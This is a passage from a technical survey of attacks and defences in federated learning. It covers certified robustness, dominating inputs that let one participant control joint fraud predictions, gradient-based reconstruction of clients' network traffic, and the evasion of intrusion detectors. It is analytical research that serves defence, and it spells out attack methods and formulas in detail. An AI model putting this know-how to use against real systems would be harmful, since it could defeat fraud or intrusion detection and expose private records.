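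The printed definition of $D$ is also wrong. It adds up the differences between the clients' class shares before taking the size of the result. Suppose the attacker's data are half cats and half dogs, while the victim's are 80 per cent cats and 20 per cent dogs. The differences are +0.3 and −0.3, which add up to zero. This always happens, because each client's shares add up to one. The distance has to be taken class by class:

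$$D = \sum_{c} \lvert p_V(c) - p_A(c) \rvert$$

This gives 0.6 in the example. Xiong and colleagues used this version in their experiments, and the derivation works with it.

Even when corrected, the bound doesn't account for differences within a class. It assumes that one client's cats look like another's and ignores the chance differences between small datasets, so it implies that two clients with the same class mix would get identical models, which real clients would not. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a small $D$ implies that the losses are close, but a large $D$ does not imply that they are far apart. Different data therefore can't guarantee protection.

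The experiments fit this reading. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the difference in loss tended to grow with $D$, with rank correlations above 0.4 and 0.5. But heterogeneous data did not usefully protect undefended models, whose accuracy under transferred attacks was below 1 per cent whether or not the clients' data were similar.

### Filtering images by their singular values

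Xiong and colleagues' defence combines adversarial training with a filter on the input. The filter uses singular value decomposition, which writes an image as a sum of simple patterns:

$$x = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each pattern $u_i v_i^{\top}$ is a grid in which every row is a multiple of the same row, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives its strength. The filter multiplies each $\sigma_i$ by a learned number $m_i$ and puts the image back together. This is meant to weaken the patterns that attacks exploit and keep those that identify the object. A 32-by-32 image has only 32 singular values per colour channel, so the filter adds few learned numbers to the model.

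Clients learn these numbers together with the network's parameters, giving equal weight to clean and adversarial images. The table shows results for VGG11, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. The attack is VMIFGSM, a repeated form of FGSM that smooths the gradient so that its examples transfer better. It ran for 100 steps with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Defence | Similar client data: clean / attacked | Heterogeneous data: clean / attacked |
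|---|---|---|
| None | 94.49% / below 1% | 87.01% / below 1% |
| Adversarial training | 93.53% / 81.57% | 86.14% / 47.52% |
| Adversarial training and filter | 92.62% / 83.26% | 83.56% / 52.58% |

Adversarial training provides most of the protection, but it protects much less when clients' data are heterogeneous. The filter added 1.7 points when clients had similar data and 5.1 points when they didn't, but lowered clean accuracy somewhat. With a larger network and heterogeneous data, it added 9.3 points and improved clean accuracy. On SVHN with heterogeneous data, it added less than two points for either network under this attack.

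These accuracies are much higher than those in the earlier studies mainly because the attacks are easier to resist. Zizzo, Zhu and Chen gave the attacker the model's parameters, whereas Xiong and colleagues prepared all four of their attacks on a surrogate. Kim and colleagues found a gap of 47 points between outsiders and insiders attacking the same hardened FedAvg model, so 83 per cent accuracy against transferred attacks is weak evidence of how well a model would resist an attacker who has its parameters.

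Xiong and colleagues report no attack adapted to their defence. An attacker who knew about the filter could include it in the gradient calculation, because the trained filter is a fixed sequence of mathematical operations. A malicious client would have its own trained filter to test attacks on. The attacker could also average the loss over several plausible filters, as the attackers of Magika did with surrogates. The filter may still help against such attacks, but we can't tell from the published results.

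### Certified robustness

All the robust accuracies so far depend on which attacks the researchers chose. *RRISE* (2026) contrasts defences tested this way, which a better attack may defeat, with randomized smoothing, which provides a guarantee covering every input change up to a certain size. The guarantee holds even if the attacker has the model's parameters, so within that limit a client has no advantage over an outsider.

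A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the next has probability $p_B$, no change with a total size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the answer. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius $R$ is 0.32 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1.

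*Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Goldhahn and colleagues, 2021) brought this method into federated training. Clients make adversarial examples against the smoothed model and train on noisy copies of them. The paper measures certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee that extends to a given radius. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was slightly lower than with central training. It hardly changed when half of each client's images came from one class.

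That test was easier than it sounds because the devices' data overlapped. The researchers simulated 1,000 devices with 500 images each, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so each image would appear on about ten devices on average.

The guaranteed radius is also small compared with the attacks in this section. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a total change of 1.74. The probabilities must be estimated from samples, typically 100,000 noisy copies with a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate, so even if all the copies received the same label, the radius for $\sigma = 0.25$ would be about 0.95. A larger $\sigma$ extends the radius but lowers accuracy, because the model has to classify noisier images.

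*Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) also certified image classifiers against rotation and translation, by varying the angle or position instead of the pixel values. When the data was divided among 10 or 20 clients, federated training improved certified accuracy by more than 20 per cent over training each client alone. With four clients, each already had enough data to do well alone. Clients could also make an ordinary federated model robust by fine-tuning it on their own altered images. These methods would not protect a malware detector, because its attacker adds code or bytes instead of rotating images.

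*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the strongest current methods for certifying classifiers against input changes measured by total size. A Lipschitz network limits how fast its scores can change as the input changes, so its guarantee needs no random sampling. For example, if the gap between the top two scores is 2 and can shrink by at most 4 per unit of change in the input, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the label.

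Sampling makes smoothing slow. *RRISE* estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or almost two minutes per photograph. It trains a second network to predict the result and calibrates the predicted radii so that they are valid with high probability. Such calibration generally assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration data, but inputs chosen by an attacker may not.

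### Certificates that check the clients' work

Clients can also sabotage adversarial training. Zizzo and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 against Krum, which protects against poisoning by keeping only the update closest to its neighbours. Malicious clients submitted a model whose gradients were of little use to PGD, although adversarial examples still existed. On MNIST, the model's robust accuracy appeared to be 82 per cent, but it fell to 0.3 per cent when the researchers rescaled the model's scores before computing the gradient.

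In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021), the server tests each new model with a certificate. The server represents all versions of an image that the attack budget permits as one geometric shape, then calculates which scores the model could give within that shape. If the correct label always scores highest, no attack within the budget can change the model's answer for that image. The method is conservative, so it may fail to certify an image that is in fact safe.

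An honestly trained CIFAR-10 model had 40 per cent robust accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255. The server could certify it on 60 per cent of the test images at 1/255, but on none at 4/255 or above. The certificate was therefore too weak to guarantee much about the finished model, but it exposed tampering. A sabotaged model appeared slightly more robust under PGD, at 44 per cent, but the server could not certify it on any test image, even at 1/255.

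Zizzo and colleagues tested this defence against an adaptive attacker, who knew exactly which images the server would check and trained the sabotaged model to pass on those images alone. On CIFAR-10, this did not produce a working model, and they report that the defence can preserve robustness against such an attacker. The server accepts a model if its accuracy scores are at least 90 per cent of the previous round's and its average loss on the certificate changes by no more than 10 per cent. This rule assumes that attackers join at random and can't coordinate over many rounds. If they could, ten successive drops of 10 per cent would leave an accuracy score at about a third of its original value.

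## Joint predictions controlled by one participant

The previous sections covered only horizontal federated systems, in which clients hold the same kinds of data about different people and each client ends up with a complete classifier. In vertical federated learning, the participants hold different data about the same people. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, give the example of a bank and a telecom operator that serve the same city and record different facts about its residents. No participant has a complete input, so they must cooperate on every prediction as well as in training. One participant can therefore tamper with part of the input to another's decision.

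### How a bank and a retailer would score a payment

Suppose a bank and an online retailer want to detect payments made with stolen cards. The bank knows its customers' spending histories and which past payments were fraudulent. The retailer knows the device, delivery address and basket contents for each order. Neither wants to share its records with the other.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*. Each participant has its own network, which turns its features into a list of numbers called an embedding. The participant with the labels, here the bank, joins the embeddings and feeds them to a "top model", which makes the prediction. During training, the bank sends the retailer the gradient of the loss with respect to the retailer's embedding, and the retailer uses it to update its network. At runtime,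 the bank sends an identifier for the payment and the retailer returns an embedding. In some systems, a separate coordinator runs the top model.

The simplest version is a logistic regression:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b)}}, \qquad a = \theta_A^{\top} x_A, \qquad b = \theta_B^{\top} x_B$$

Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the retailer's and the bank's features, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are their weights, and $p$ is the probability of fraud. Suppose the bank blocks a payment when $p$ is above one half, which happens when $a + b$ is above 0.

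In an invented example, the bank's part $b$ always lies between −3 and 3. A payment with a stolen card has $b = 2.5$ and $a = 1$, so $p$ is 97 per cent and the bank blocks it. A criminal who controls the retailer's system could change its data so that $a = -2.6$. This payment would then go through, but the bank would still block one with $b = 3$. With $a = -3.5$, every payment would go through, whatever the bank knows about it.

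### What counts as a dominating input

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, call an input of this last kind an adversarial dominating input. Formally, $x_A^*$ is one if

$$\operatorname{Var}_{x_B \sim D_B}\big[f(x_A^*, x_B)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $f$ is the model's score for the label the attacker wants, $D_B$ is the distribution of the other participants' normal data, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. In words, the score hardly changes when the others' data change. With $a = -3.5$, $p$ still varies between 0.2 and 38 per cent, so a strict $\varepsilon$ would require a more extreme value. With $a = -10$, $p$ stays below 0.1 per cent.

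The experiments use a simpler test. An input counts as dominating if the model returns the attacker's label for at least 95 per cent of the other participants' test inputs, or 99 per cent in a stricter version.

Pang and colleagues prove that dominating inputs exist if the attacker can use values of any size. In logistic regression, a large enough positive or negative $a$ reaches the flat part of the curve, where $b$ makes almost no difference. Their proof for neural networks is less useful to an attacker. It assumes a one-layer top model that replaces negative totals with zero, and it uses an input that pushes the total for the attacker's label below zero. The score for that label then stays at zero, its lowest possible value, which does nothing to make the model choose that label. When the inputs must stay within limits, the proofs hold only under further conditions. For example, if the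 retailer's normal data can produce only values of $a$ between −2 and 2, no normal value can outweigh a $b$ of 3.

### Finding one by gradients or by fuzz testing

The gradient method starts from an ordinary input and adds small changes. If $V$ is the total change so far, the next change $\delta$ is chosen to minimise

$$\alpha \left\lVert \frac{\partial \operatorname{Var}(\text{output})}{\partial x_B} \right\rVert_1 + \beta\, L(x_A + V + \delta,\; x_B,\; y_{\text{target}}) + \gamma \lVert \delta \rVert_2$$

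The first term, called the saliency score, measures how strongly the other participant's data still affect the output. The second is the loss for the attacker's chosen label. The third keeps the change small, and the attack uses it only when the altered input must stay within a normal range. The numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the three terms.

The program repeats this for a sample of the other participant's inputs, so the changes add up to a single change that works against all of them. A sample of 20 was enough for handwritten digits, because the changes needed for different inputs point in similar directions.

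In the black-box version, the attacker cannot see the other participant's model, so it estimates gradients from small differences in the joint prediction. Pang and colleagues assume that a few customers collude with the attacker. These customers give the bank ordinary records and slightly altered versions of them, and tell the attacker what both contain. The attacker needs new joint predictions for these customers at every update, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a bank might notice if it examined its customers' data closely.

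Their second method, grey-box fuzz testing, is meant for developers who want to find weaknesses before an attacker does. It mutates inputs as software fuzzers do, but where those keep inputs that reach new parts of the code, it keeps inputs that lower the other participants' saliency scores, which all participants agree to calculate and share. It found 2,320 dominating inputs in 92 hours.

### How often one participant fixed the outcome

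Pang and colleagues tested logistic regression, a split neural network and a system that answers questions about pictures, using the federated learning frameworks FATE and FedML. The table shows how many of the attacker's inputs dominated at the 95 per cent level. For the picture questions, an input counted only if it controlled the answers to all the questions about a picture. The last three columns give results for the black-box attack.

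| Dataset | Attacker's data | Ordinary inputs | Altered without limit | Altered within a normal range | Normal range, no sample of others' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | Image features (other side: text) | 0% | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Credit | 13 of 23 features | 25% | 99% | 54% | 54% |
| Vehicle | 9 of 18 features | 1% | 96% | 87% | 57% |
| MNIST | Left half of each digit | 1% | 79% | 34% | 16% |
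| VQA v2.0 | Pictures (other side: questions) | 1% | 42% | 11% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | Features of the left half | 3% | 98% | 91% | 69% |

In the last column, the attacker knew only the range of the other participant's features. The attack on picture questions did better with this more limited information, which suggests that the figures vary considerably between runs. At the stricter 99 per cent level, success within a normal range fell to 5 per cent on MNIST and 44 per cent on CIFAR-10.

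Credit, a collection of credit card payment records, is the closest of these datasets to fraud detection. A quarter of its ordinary inputs dominated the joint prediction. The black-box attack did little better than random selection, as 54 per cent of the inputs it computed within a normal range dominated, compared with 53 per cent of inputs drawn at random from the range of the attacker's normal data. With white-box access, the attack reached 88 per cent.

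On the other datasets, few or no random inputs dominated, apart from 11 per cent on Vehicle. Ordinary adversarial examples rarely dominated either. When Pang and colleagues applied FGSM to the attacker's half of the input, 0.2 per cent of the results dominated on MNIST and 1.8 per cent on CIFAR-10. FGSM computes a change that works with one particular input from the other participant, and a different input usually restores a normal prediction.

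### Why splitting the input creates the weakness

Dominating inputs depend on who supplies the data at runtime, whereas ordinary evasion needs only a finished classifier. A central model that read both companies' records could contain the same formula, and a corrupt retailer could send it the same false values, but the model's operator could inspect them. In a vertical system, the bank sees only an embedding, because the system is designed to hide the retailer's records.

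The attacker's power grows with its share of the features. When Pang and colleagues gave one participant 19 of the 28 columns of each MNIST digit, 72 per cent of its ordinary inputs controlled the joint prediction without any attack, compared with fewer than 1 per cent under an equal split. The researchers recommend that participants contribute comparable amounts of information, although a bank and a retailer can't easily choose how informative their records are.

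Adding participants also weakens the attack, because each then holds less of the input. On MNIST, the success rate of the white-box attack within a normal range fell from 35 per cent with two participants to 9 per cent with three and 3 per cent with five. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 99 per cent to 51 and then 49 per cent. Pang and colleagues consider this limited protection, since most real vertical systems have two participants and few have more than four.

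### The effect on payments to the other participants

Participants are often paid for each prediction according to how much their data contributed, so a dominating input can bring the attacker money as well as control. FATE and FedML did not calculate payments, so Pang and colleagues estimated each participant's share of the payment from its saliency score. With dominating inputs, the attacker's share rose from 49 to 86 per cent on NUS-WIDE, from 43 to 83 per cent on MNIST and from 46 to 86 per cent on Credit.

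The attack is designed to reduce the others' saliency scores, so a payment rule based on those scores is especially easy for it to exploit. The Credit result also doesn't fit the method described. In logistic regression, the gradients of $p$ with respect to the two participants' features are $p(1-p)\theta_A$ and $p(1-p)\theta_B$. The attacker's share is then

$$\frac{\lVert \theta_A \rVert_1}{\lVert \theta_A \rVert_1 + \lVert \theta_B \rVert_1}$$

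which depends only on the trained weights. Changing the input cannot raise it from 46 to 86 per cent. Pang and colleagues presumably used a different calculation for this dataset, perhaps one that multiplies each gradient by the input.

### Defences

Adversarial training gave little protection. On MNIST, 33 per cent of white-box attacks within a normal range still succeeded, compared with 35 per cent before. On Credit, success rose from 88 to 96 per cent. The training used ordinary adversarial examples, which do not make a model keep using every participant's input.

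A detector that clustered the participants' local outputs distinguished dominating inputs from normal ones with 60 to 85 per cent accuracy at the 95 per cent level, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It needs known examples of both kinds of input and access to the attacker's local outputs. Inspecting the raw inputs instead would probably not help, because a classifier trained to recognise the attacks that stayed within a normal range did barely better than chance.

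Pang and colleagues also retrained models on dominating inputs they had already found. This stopped 64 per cent of those inputs on MNIST and 94 per cent on CIFAR-10, with almost no loss of accuracy. The test covered only known inputs, and a new search might find others. Retraining works by giving the honest participant more influence, which that participant could later abuse.

*On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) instead proposes a way to check the supplier's work. The supplier's data are encrypted and sealed, and a trusted execution environment detects any later tampering. The participant that requested the prediction can then audit the embeddings it receives and stop the joint prediction if they are wrong. This audit would not catch records that were false before the supplier sealed them. Zhao and colleagues also point out that if a suspect is expelled,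 the other participants would typically have to rebuild the system, because the top model needs every participant's embedding.

### Later attacks and doubts about their assumptions

In *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider an outside attacker who intercepts messages between participants and the server. The attacker can alter only some of the embeddings, usually those of two participants out of six to ten, and learns from earlier attempts which ones to choose. Across six datasets, 38 to 99 per cent of inputs received the label the attacker wanted, but the attacker could query the server up to 2,000 times per input. The best defence, which passed the embeddings through a network trained to reconstruct clean ones, weakened the attack but did not stop it. Authenticating the messages should block an outside attacker but would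 not stop a dishonest participant.

Liu and Jiang, in *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning*, object that Pang and colleagues' attacker needs resource-intensive queries and other participants' data. Liu and Jiang's attacker uses neither. It trains a substitute for the top model on labelled images from another source, with the help of gradients it received during federated training, then uses the substitute to prepare dominating inputs. They report a success rate of 96 per cent. The attacker still needs labelled examples of the class it wants the model to predict, and a retailer may find fraud records much harder to collect than photographs.

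The doubts that Zhao and colleagues raise about backdoor attacks on vertical systems apply here too. When they tested nine such attacks under the same conditions, one attack's success rate ranged from 7 to 99 per cent depending on the dataset. A participant without the labels also may not know what the model is meant to predict, or see its predictions. In the payment example, the retailer would know the purpose of the system and could see whether a payment went through. But it might never see the score, and Pang and colleagues' method uses small changes in the score to estimate gradients.

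### What the attacker learns about the others' features

A successful dominating input reveals very little about the other participants' data, because the prediction hardly depends on that data. Pang and colleagues report that the attack fails if the attacker starts with no knowledge of the others' data, not even its range. Fuzz testing discloses the saliency scores, and the researchers consider the privacy risk low but not zero.

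A participant can learn more by supplying honest data. In the logistic regression above, a retailer that sees $p$ and knows its own part $a$ can calculate the bank's part:

$$b = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - a$$

If $p = 0.2$ and $a = -0.5$, then $b$ is about −0.9. This value is the bank's overall assessment of the payment, without the individual facts behind it. To work out those facts, the retailer would also need the bank's weights, and even then the equation gives an exact answer only when just one feature is unknown.

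*Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents several ways to infer features from joint predictions. *PRIVEE* (2025) studies a strong form of the threat, in which the participant with the labels has white-box access to the whole joint model and sees its confidence scores. It proposes obscuring those scores before releasing them.

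## Federated intrusion detection and traffic reconstructed from updates

An intrusion detection system monitors a network for signs of attack, such as malware spreading between computers. Some systems search for signatures of known attacks, while anomaly-based systems learn what normal traffic looks like and flag traffic that deviates from it. Anomaly-based systems can catch new attacks, but they may raise false alarms when normal traffic changes.

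### Why network owners would train a detector together

Traffic records are sensitive because they show which computers communicate, when and how much. These records are already spread across devices, routers and organisations, and central training requires copying them to one server, which can expose private information (Liu, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems*).

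In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, Bi, Li and colleagues (2024) add that privacy laws and phone platforms' rules limit what data security companies can collect, although detectors need fresh data to keep up with attackers. Organisations may also not disclose attacks on themselves, to protect their reputations. In a test on text-message spam, the federated detector caught 99.03 per cent of the spam and was right about 99.05 per cent of the messages it flagged. The figures for a centrally trained detector were 98.79 and 99.23 per cent.

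The other argument for federated training is that a detector trained on an attack against one client can protect the rest. Rey, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues tested this in *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* (2021), using traffic recorded from nine devices, including doorbells, security cameras and a thermostat. The recordings covered normal use and infection by Mirai or BASHLITE, malware that turns devices into remotely controlled attackers. Eight clients each held data from one device, and the researchers kept the ninth device's data for testing.

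One of the detectors was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it. The clients trained it only on normal traffic, so it rebuilds unfamiliar traffic badly, and a large reconstruction error raises an alarm.

| Training | Attack traffic caught, new device | False alarms, clients' own devices | False alarms, new device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 87.8% | 2.6% | 40.3% |
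| Federated, 30 rounds | 99.98% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| Central | 99.98% | 4.4% | 7.2% |

A detector trained on one device mistook much of another device's normal traffic for an attack. Federated training largely solved this and performed almost as well as central training. But the detector classifies each packet separately, so wrongly flagging 7 per cent of normal packets would produce a very large number of false alarms unless the system combined several classifications before raising an alarm.

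### Tests of poisoning, and few of evasion

Rey and colleagues also tested poisoning attacks, in which malicious clients interfere with training. In their "model cancelling" attack, one client in eight sends back the global model multiplied by −7. The other seven send roughly the original model, so the sum is close to zero and averaging erases almost everything the detector has learned. With plain averaging, the attacked detector consistently gave the same answer for all traffic. Taking the median of each parameter instead helped on average, but the detector still failed completely in the worst of 45 runs. The study treated privacy as out of scope and left evasion for future work.

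Later studies have mostly continued to examine poisoning. Bi and colleagues found that it did little harm when attackers controlled a realistic share of clients. When 5 per cent of the clients reversed all their labels, accuracy fell by at most 0.14 percentage points. When 40 per cent did so, the spam detector's accuracy fell by almost 99 points. Bi and colleagues assumed a trustworthy server and secure connections, so they did not test attacks that read clients' updates.

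*WeiDetect* (Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues, 2025) also studies poisoning. Its attackers alter records with FGSM and PGD, methods associated with evasion, and put the altered records into the training data. In the proposed defence, the server tests each client's model on data the server holds and discards models with unusual scores.

Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, had one of three clients reverse up to 60 per cent of its labels. The joint detector's accuracy changed by no more than 0.02 points, because the detector used a vote among 300 decision trees, 200 of which came from honest clients. FedAvg has no such vote, and Muallem and colleagues expect it to be more vulnerable. They cite a 2026 review that describes poisoning as the main unsolved problem in federated intrusion detection.

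The studies from 2024 to 2026 therefore don't provide the evasion test that Rey and colleagues left for future work. Telila and colleagues attacked federated detectors at runtime, but those detectors examined electricity readings. *CELEST* (2022) comes closer. It describes a federated malware detector that ran on two university networks and was tested against an attacker who kept changing the internet addresses and domain names used to control infected computers. The detector remained effective, which the paper attributes to its many features and participants. The paper warns that a determined attacker might still evade detection by making traffic look normal to every participant.

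*FedDef* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examines evasion in more detail, but the attacker it considers first steals data. Nguyen and colleagues classify FedDef as a defence against evasion in their review, though it is mainly a privacy defence, intended to make evasion harder by denying the attacker useful data.

### How a server reconstructs a client's traffic

The attacker in this study controls the server and is "honest but curious", meaning it runs the training correctly but examines each client's update. The study assumes the attacker knows the model, the loss function, the client's batch size and the range of every feature. Knowing the ranges is plausible, because the clients in Rey and colleagues' system report the highest and lowest values of all 115 features so that everyone can scale the data the same way.

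An update reveals a gradient. If client $k$ starts from the global model $w_t$, takes one step of size $\eta$ and returns $w_{t+1}^k$, the server can calculate

$$\nabla_w L(w_t, x, y) = \frac{w_t - w_{t+1}^k}{\eta}$$

where $x$ is the client's record and $y$ its label. Gradient leakage works backwards from this gradient to the record. One method, called an inversion attack, finds it by trial and correction:

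1. The server makes up a random record $x^*$ and label $y^*$.
2. It computes the gradient they would produce in the model it sent to the client.
3. It measures how far this gradient is from the client's.
4. It adjusts $x^*$ and $y^*$ to reduce the difference, then returns to step 2.

In symbols, the server looks for

$$\min_{x^*,\,y^*} \; \big\lVert \nabla_w L(w_t, x^*, y^*) - \nabla_w L(w_t, x, y) \big\rVert_2$$

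Like PGD, reconstruction keeps the model fixed and changes the input, but it does so to match a gradient instead of to raise the loss. Chen and colleagues also force the result into the permitted range and round features that take only whole values, such as network protocol codes.

When the update comes from a single record, a second method needs no search. Suppose the first layer computes $z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j + b_i$ for each of its units. By the chain rule,

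$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_j = \frac{\partial L / \partial W_{ij}}{\partial L / \partial b_i}$$

The server can recover the record if some unit's bias gradient is not zero, by dividing the gradients of that unit's weights by its bias gradient. For example, if the bias gradient is 0.5 and the gradients of the unit's three weights are 0.1, 0.35 and 0, the record is (0.2, 0.7, 0). Researchers call this an extraction attack.

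When a batch contains several records, their gradients add up and the division gives a weighted mixture of the records. Chen and colleagues state that extraction works only when the batch size is one. That is true of their formula, which combines all the units. But in a network like theirs, some units may respond to only one record in the batch, and dividing the gradients of such a unit still gives that record exactly.

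Chen and colleagues' privacy score is the average difference between the real and reconstructed features. A continuous feature contributes its absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1, and a discrete feature contributes 1 if it is wrong. (The formula in the paper accidentally reverses the rule for discrete features.) A score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, so higher scores mean more privacy. In one example without a defence, the server recovered the connection's duration, protocol and service exactly, and the score was 0.00066.

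### The theft comes before the evasion

The privacy breach is complete once the server reconstructs the traffic during training, even if the attacker never uses the data. Chen and colleagues also consider two ways an attacker could use the reconstructed traffic to evade detection after training.

In the first, the attacker trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 100 reconstructed records of normal traffic. One part of the GAN generates artificial records from random numbers, and another part is trained to distinguish them from real ones, until the artificial records look convincing. In the second, the attacker alters 100 reconstructed records of malicious traffic with PGD or a similar method until a detector classifies them as harmless.

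Evasion therefore uses the stolen data but did not expose it. Whether evasion can itself reveal data is a separate question.

### Sending updates from altered data

FedDef tries to make the theft useless. Before each training step, the client replaces its record and label with a false pair, $x'$ and $y'$, and computes its update from those. A successful reconstruction then gives the server the false record. The client finds the pair by minimising

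$$\max\big(0,\,\delta - \lVert x' - x\rVert_2\big) + \big\lvert y'_{\min} - y'_c \big\rvert + \alpha \max\big(0,\, \lVert g' - g\rVert_2 - \epsilon\big)$$

Here $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients from the real and false pairs. The first term pushes the false record at least a distance $\delta$ away from the real one. The second term pushes $y'_c$, the value that the false label gives to the correct class $c$, down to the lowest of all the classes. The third term keeps the false gradient close to the real one so that the detector still learns. A smaller $\alpha$ gives more weight to privacy.

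These aims conflict. For a single record, the extraction formula shows that the first layer's gradient normally determines the record, so two different records can't produce the same gradient. Chen and colleagues recommend $\epsilon = 0$, and their proof that training converges assumes that the gradients differ by no more than $\epsilon$. If the gradients did match exactly, the false record would be the same as the real one and would protect nothing. In practice the client stops after about 40 optimisation steps, and the privacy comes from the difference that remains between the gradients.

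FedDef's label protection also has a weakness. It deliberately gives the correct class the lowest reconstructed value, which misleads the simulated attacker, who picks the class with the highest. An attacker who knew about the defence could pick the class with the lowest value instead.

### Reconstruction with and without the defence

The researchers used four public network traffic datasets: KDD99, Mirai, CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15. For each dataset, ten clients trained a small neural network. The table shows the detector's accuracy and how often the attacker recovered the correct label from an untrained model, with $\alpha = 1$.

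| Dataset | Detector accuracy: no defence / FedDef | Labels recovered: no defence / FedDef |
|---|---|---|
| KDD99 | 99.6% / 98.7% | 100% / 1% |
| Mirai | 92.3% / 92.2% | 100% / 97% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 98.2% / 97.1% | 100% / 92% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 74.6% / 72.0% | 100% / 6% |

FedDef barely protected the labels in Mirai and CIC-IDS2017, which have only two classes, normal and malicious. It protected the other features much better. At this early stage, the privacy score was almost 0 without a defence and about 0.6 to 0.7 with FedDef. The best alternative, differential privacy, adds random noise to the gradients and scored about 0.1 to 0.4.

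Once the model was well trained, its gradients shrank and inversion worked less well, giving privacy scores of 0.2 to 0.5 even without a defence. Extraction remained accurate because it depends on the ratio of two gradients, not on their size.

### What the evasion figures measure

The paper's main evasion tables report detector accuracy, the share of the attacker's records that the detector still flags as malicious. Higher accuracy is better for the defender, and the evasion rate is 100 per cent minus the accuracy. One caption elsewhere in the paper describes lower accuracy as better, which is true only for the attacker.

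The next table gives the results for PGD. The researchers attacked both the federated detector and Kitsune, an anomaly detector built from several autoencoders. They trained Kitsune separately on the same datasets.

| Dataset | Federated detector: no defence / FedDef | Kitsune: no defence / FedDef |
|---|---|---|
| KDD99 | 0% / 57% | 16% / 100% |
| Mirai | 0% / 75% | 4% / 100% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0% / 74% | 100% / 100% |
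| UNSW-NB15 | 0% / 65% | 0% / 100% |

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the federated detector caught at least 91 per cent of the altered records on every dataset, and with $\alpha = 0.25$ it caught them all. The paper's claim that FedDef reduces accuracy by less than 3 per cent applies to $\alpha = 1$, but on UNSW-NB15 the two stronger settings reduced it by 3.6 and 4 points.

Kitsune gives each record an anomaly score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The average scores show how much of the evasion PGD caused.

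| Dataset | Alarm threshold | No defence, before PGD | No defence, after PGD | FedDef, before PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD99 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 1.06 |
| Mirai | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 1.24 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.80 |

Mirai was the only dataset on which PGD moved the average score of the reconstructed malicious records from above Kitsune's threshold to below it. On KDD99 and UNSW-NB15, the average was already below the threshold, so Kitsune would have missed many of the records without any alteration. On CIC-IDS2017, Kitsune still caught them all after the attack. The federated detector on CIC-IDS2017 also classified the reconstructed malicious records as benign before any alteration, so one of the other attacks made no changes to them.

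FedDef achieved perfect results against Kitsune because the attacker recovered false records so unlike normal traffic that Kitsune flagged them at once. The results show that these records were a poor starting point for evasion, not that either detector had become harder to evade.

An attacker who controls the server also has little need to steal malicious records, because it already has the global model and can apply PGD to its own attack traffic or to records from a public dataset. FedDef does not prevent this. Chen and colleagues do not report a comparison between attacks that start from stolen records and attacks that start from these other sources, which would show how much the theft adds. Against Kitsune, the PGD attack also needs that detector's parameters, which running the federated server does not provide.

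The client's normal traffic is more useful to steal, because it shows the attacker what to imitate on that network. Chen and colleagues cite TANTRA, an attack that learns the timing of harmless packets and reproduces it in malicious traffic. Their own test with a GAN is less convincing, because the GAN learned only from normal traffic and nothing ensured that its records would carry out an attack, so accepting them may not have been a mistake. Early in training, the artificial records evaded Kitsune on most datasets with no defence or with the rival defences, but never with FedDef. On CIC-IDS2017, they evaded the federated detector even with FedDef.

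The researchers altered lists of features, not real traffic, and left generating packets to future work. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) notes that attacks on intrusion detectors often ignore the inverse mapping problem, which is how to turn altered features back into real traffic. In most of the tests, PGD could move each feature by up to 16 per cent of its range. A packet's size might change by that much, but its network protocol is a category and can't change by a fraction.

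### How much a real update would reveal

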